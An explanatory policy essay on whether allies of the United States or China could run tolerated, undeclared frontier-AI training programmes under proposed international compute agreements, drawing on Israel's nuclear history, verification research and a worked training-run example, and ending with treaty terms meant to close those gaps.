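Saudi Arabia would be the hardest neighbour to predict, because it is negotiating over enrichment and could cite an Israeli declaration to demand better terms. Washington could reduce that risk by settling the Saudi agreement first and telling Arab governments privately what it planned to say. It could also begin with the classified briefing that Rubio offered, where Congress could ask about Israel's red lines without a change in public policy. However, a leak could force the administration to confirm the arsenal before it was ready.

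## Could allies of the leading AI states run tolerated, undeclared programmes?

As of December 2026, no binding international agreement limits frontier AI, the most capable systems in development. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a common framework for managing AI risks (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

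The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). When their presidents met on 25 September, they agreed only to continue the dialogue and to discuss a way to notify each other of incidents, according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026).

An ally of either country therefore has no limit to evade yet, but researchers have drafted possible agreements in some detail. The Israeli case suggests where a protecting government could quietly make an exception to them.

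### What the proposals would limit

Developers train an AI model by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is a rough guide to how capable the model will be, so most proposals limit that number or the specialised chips that perform the operations.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of AI much smarter than people, has published a full draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose these rules:

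- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as many for its V3 model.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Governments must declare every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to reach the banned level.
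- A technical body monitors the declared sites continuously. An Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, supervises that body and can veto its decisions.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the task of checking such rules into verifying the declared uses of AI chips and making sure there are no undeclared ones. It describes six methods: security features inside chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could start using the last three fairly soon, but the technical methods need much more development before they could withstand determined cheating.

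*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a global chip registry and checks on chip buyers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on research, since better AI methods could let developers build a powerful model with fewer operations.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Who declares | Who checks |
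| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | Governments | A technical body, plus the United States and China separately |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | No fixed cap; rules for work that uses thousands of chips for months | Whoever uses the chips | Monitoring devices, interviewers and intelligence agencies |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | Training above a ceiling that experts would revise | Chip suppliers, through a registry | Auditors of supply chains and computing records |
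| Scher, 2026 | Whatever research an agreement bans | Organisations able to do that research | International inspectors |

None of these verification methods is ready to use. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the available methods vary in maturity and that finding ones both countries accept will take more research and testing.

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues note that Israel, India and Pakistan built nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and they propose denying AI chips to countries outside their own agreement. Israel refused to join the NPT and kept its protector's help, but an ally could not easily do the same under this agreement. It would be more likely to join and leave something out of its declarations. Its protector would then have to tolerate a fellow member breaking the agreement, whereas Israel broke no promise under the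 NPT.

### Sellers with reasons not to ask

Norway had a right to inspect the heavy water it sold Israel, but it had commercial and diplomatic reasons not to exercise that right. Chip sellers would have similar reasons. A company that questioned a large customer could lose the account, and a government that had licensed the sale would have to admit a mistake.

Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would get 14 days' notice of each chip transfer and would have to approve it, so the checking wouldn't be left to the seller. Inspectors could also watch the transfer. But sales between members carry a presumption of approval, so an ally would normally get the chips it ordered.

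Sellers may also want inspections if inspections let them sell more. Baker and colleagues point out that Washington restricts exports of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries. If it could verify how buyers used the chips, it might allow some of those sales. Norway didn't have this incentive, because an inspection could only have embarrassed it.

A seller of AI chips would also keep its influence for longer. Norway lost most of its influence over Israel once Dimona was running, but AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, so a seller that failed to ask questions about the first delivery could still ask before replacing the chips.

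An American ally's undeclared AI programme would be easier to tolerate than Israel's nuclear programme in one respect, because the government responsible for exporting the technology would also be the ally's protector. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, whereas France and Norway supplied Israel's nuclear programme, and Washington could at least have pressed them to enforce their terms. If an American ally misused the chips, only a rival would have a strong interest in complaining.

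### Inspectors without enough access

The American scientists who visited Dimona had too little time, notice and freedom to find the underground plant. Dimona's staff once had about eight weeks to prepare for a visit. The MIRI draft would let inspectors stay at declared sites continuously and demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours.

Two provisions could still leave gaps. One might give foreign inspectors less physical access to sites that matter for national security and rely more on automatic monitoring there. Scher and colleagues included it because armies and intelligence agencies may not want anyone monitoring their data centres, but concede that it could look unfair. A government could request this lighter treatment for the site that most needed close inspection.

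The draft also requires the United States and China to agree before inspectors can enter a suspected site, so either could protect an ally by withholding consent. The country under inspection must approve the inspectors and need not accept more than 20 such inspections a year. An ally could therefore reject individual inspectors, as Israel did in 1969 with one member of the American team.

Even a stronger right to inspect might go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. Scher notes that no country has ever used this right.

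### A protector that gains from silence

Washington gained no weapons of its own by tolerating Israel's arsenal. A state that tolerated an ally's undeclared AI programme might gain more, because copying a finished model costs very little. Even if that state had agreed to a cap, it could obtain from its ally a system it had promised not to build. This is speculation, but the state would have a motive to help the programme as well as to ignore it.

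On the other hand, the protector would find it harder to control what others knew. The Soviet Union had no right to see American reports on Dimona. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body must give both the United States and China everything it learns, and each country would also run its own verification. Neither could suppress a report about its own ally without the other knowing.

Knowing about an undeclared programme would not be enough to force action, because the Executive Council decides by consensus. The two powers might also find it convenient to overlook programmes run by each other's allies.

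Whether leaders tolerated an ally's programme would depend largely on how dangerous they thought the systems were. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. A president who agreed would have as much reason to stop a friend as an enemy. Kissinger, by contrast, had little reason to fear that Israel would use its bomb on the United States. But if leaders saw the cap as a cautious guess, they might treat an ally's modest excess as a technicality. They seem much more likely to tolerate that than a project they thought could escape human control.

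### Ambiguous signals and insiders

After the 1979 flash, officials who would have found it politically damaging to blame Israel could point to an innocent explanation. The MIRI draft would give inspectors many more signals, including power use, heat, network traffic and the movement of chips. But a power meter can only show how heavily a data centre is being used, so inspectors would need other evidence to tell what it is computing.

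*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that other experts can check, while AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. This difference matters less for a cap on training, where inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, than for deciding whether a particular computation broke the rules.

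Baker and colleagues describe a method in which trusted computers would repeat part of the declared work and check that it accounts for the activity that sensors recorded. If the method worked, a mismatch would be harder to dismiss than a satellite's reading of a distant flash. But it still has unsolved technical problems, so for now a protector looking for an innocent explanation could usually find one.

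Insiders might supply better evidence. Under the MIRI draft, governments could not punish people who reported violations and would have to offer them asylum. Mordechai Vanunu had neither protection when he revealed Israel's nuclear programme. Scher suggests rewards modelled on an American programme for reporting financial crime, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

However, Baker and colleagues caution that whistleblowing depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Vanunu was one of many employees at Dimona. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies had about 5,000 researchers in total in 2025, but Scher expects AI systems to do much or even all of the research by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret programme would then need fewer people, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers.

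Vanunu's photographs also led to little action, because no government had to respond to them. Under the MIRI draft, a credible report could lead to an inspection, but only if the United States and China both consented.

### Penalties that wait for a finding

American aid laws penalise a country only after the president determines that it has done something the laws cover. The MIRI draft has a similar weakness, because the Executive Council would have to find a violation before it could call for sanctions or make a country give up its chips, and the protector could block that finding.

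But silence would protect an ally less than it protected Israel. Any member with credible evidence of the programme could impose its own trade restrictions. As a last resort, it could sabotage or bomb the site, and the other members promise not to retaliate if the attack is proportionate. The Council would review the attack afterwards.

This combination is dangerous because a rival that could not get an inspection approved would still have permission to use force. Even governments that have a peaceful option don't always try it. Israel, for example, bombed Syria's reactor without first giving the IAEA its evidence. The draft would give governments more reason to skip the peaceful option.

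### A 58-day training run

Suppose an ally has a data centre with 50,000 accelerators, as engineers call AI chips, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. That is about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed. The time needed to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times MIRI's cap, is:

50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁹) = 5 million seconds ≈ 58 days

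The site would pass the cap itself in about 14 hours. If each accelerator, with its share of the servers and cooling, uses 1.4 kilowatts, the whole site draws:

50,000 × 1.4 kilowatts = 70 megawatts

A rival would probably know the building existed. Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies can probably find sites with as few as about 10,000.

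But the ally would not need to hide the building. Companies also use large numbers of AI chips to run existing models for customers, so a training run drawing 70 megawatts could look like ordinary commercial use to outside observers.

Inspectors inside a data centre would have a better chance. With the methods of 2025, chips exchange far more data when they train a model than when they run one. Inspectors who could measure the network traffic, or limit its speed, could probably tell which the chips were doing. This test might stop working if training methods changed.

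Inspectors would also need to be on site all the time. Under the MIRI draft, governments update their chip registers every 90 days, so a 58-day training run could begin and end between two updates. Visits every six months, as Kennedy wanted at Dimona, could also miss whole runs.

The choice of limit also matters. According to Al Ramiah and colleagues, regulatory proposals often mention a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. With H100s, this site would be rated at about 5 × 10¹⁹, half the threshold. A rule based only on speed would not cover the site, even though it could far exceed a limit on total training compute.

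### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it helps to know which nuclear policies would fail for AI. The differences would make a tolerated AI programme harder to run than Israel's in some ways and easier in others.

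The supply of advanced chips is much easier to control than the supply of uranium was. Israel could buy uranium from several countries after France cut it off, but TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines needed to print their finest features. China has begun to build its own supply chain, but most countries could not make competitive chips without foreign help.

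However, the number of chips needed is falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that reaching a given capability takes about a third as many operations each year as the year before. If that continued for two years, the ally could train an equally capable model in the same 58 days with about 5,600 accelerators and 8 megawatts. That site would be smaller than those MIRI thinks intelligence agencies can probably find.

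The MIRI draft would ban the research behind these savings, but small experiments are hard to police. Scher cites a 2025 study of the new methods used in two leading models. It found that developers had worked out about half of the methods with less computing power than eight H100s provide. No known method can reliably find every cluster that small. But researchers need larger tests to learn which ideas still work in big models, and those tests would be easier to detect.

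A finished model is also harder to take away than a bomb. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and compare the result with a reactor's records, but a government that surrendered its chips could keep a copy of the model and run it elsewhere. By mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above MIRI's cap, and MIRI accepts that people will keep using many of them because their owners had released them publicly.

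Unlike a nuclear deterrent, an AI system could help a government with research, espionage or cyberattacks without other countries knowing about it. The government would have less need to hint that the system exists, and an ally that tolerated it might never have to explain its silence. A tolerated AI programme could therefore stay secret, which would make it harder for other countries to challenge than Israel's widely known arsenal.

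### How likely is tolerance?

The United States tolerated the nuclear programmes of Israel and Pakistan, which gives some reason to expect similar tolerance under an AI agreement, though it did not tolerate those of South Korea and Taiwan. Hatz reports a common criticism that AI agreements run by a group of advanced countries could deepen the division between privileged states and everyone else, as critics say the nuclear system did. A Council of two members, each with a veto, would give both plenty of opportunity to favour their allies.

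The opposite view is that tolerance would be impractical, because the ally would depend on a few chip makers, the rival power would see the inspectors' reports, and the protector itself might be in danger. This is a strong argument against a large secret data centre, but a weaker one against forbidden work at a declared data centre. Everyone could know about the building, and the protector would only have to avoid asking what was done there. Dimona was also a known site where secret work took place.

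Others think the conduct of the leading states matters more than that of their allies. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Nuclear history supports the first claim. One study that Hatz reviews argues that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it believed the plan would preserve American dominance. The same study argues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

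The leading states are currently the main obstacle to a limit on advanced AI. President Trump said at the September summit that he would "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI, according to Mills. Allies cannot undermine a limit that the United States and China have not accepted. If the two countries did agree on one, how they treated their allies would be one of the main tests of whether they meant it.

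### Treaty terms that would make tolerance harder

Negotiators could write an agreement so that a protector had to act openly to shield an ally, instead of merely doing nothing. These terms would help:

- **Inspections go ahead unless members vote to stop them.** Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it takes three-quarters of the executive council to block a challenge inspection. An AI council would need more than two members for this to work, and a country should not vote on its own ally's case.
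- **Chips stay off if inspectors cannot check them.** The MIRI draft already contains this rule. It should apply equally to military sites, where a government could choose between privacy and computing power.
- **The technical body holds the inspection rights, not the seller.** It could refuse replacement chips until the buyer had passed its checks, so a supplier could not let the right lapse as Norway did.
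- **The technical body publishes a regular list of sites it could not verify.** An ally's site would appear on the list without any government having to accuse it.
- **Penalties follow from the technical body's findings.** Members could still waive them, but only in public and for a limited time.
- **Non-members get no chips, even if they are allies.** Negotiators would have to rule out exemptions like the one that nuclear exporters gave India.
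- **Insiders can seek asylum in a neutral country.** Someone who exposed an American ally and then fled to China would look like a spy, and the protector could use that to discredit the evidence.

Each of these terms would make the agreement harder to sign. MIRI offered lighter inspection of sensitive sites to make its draft more acceptable, and neither Washington nor Beijing would readily give up its veto. If negotiators could get only one, the rule that unchecked chips stay off would probably be the best choice. No one would have to prove a violation or accuse an ally, and the ally would be the one to suffer from any delay.
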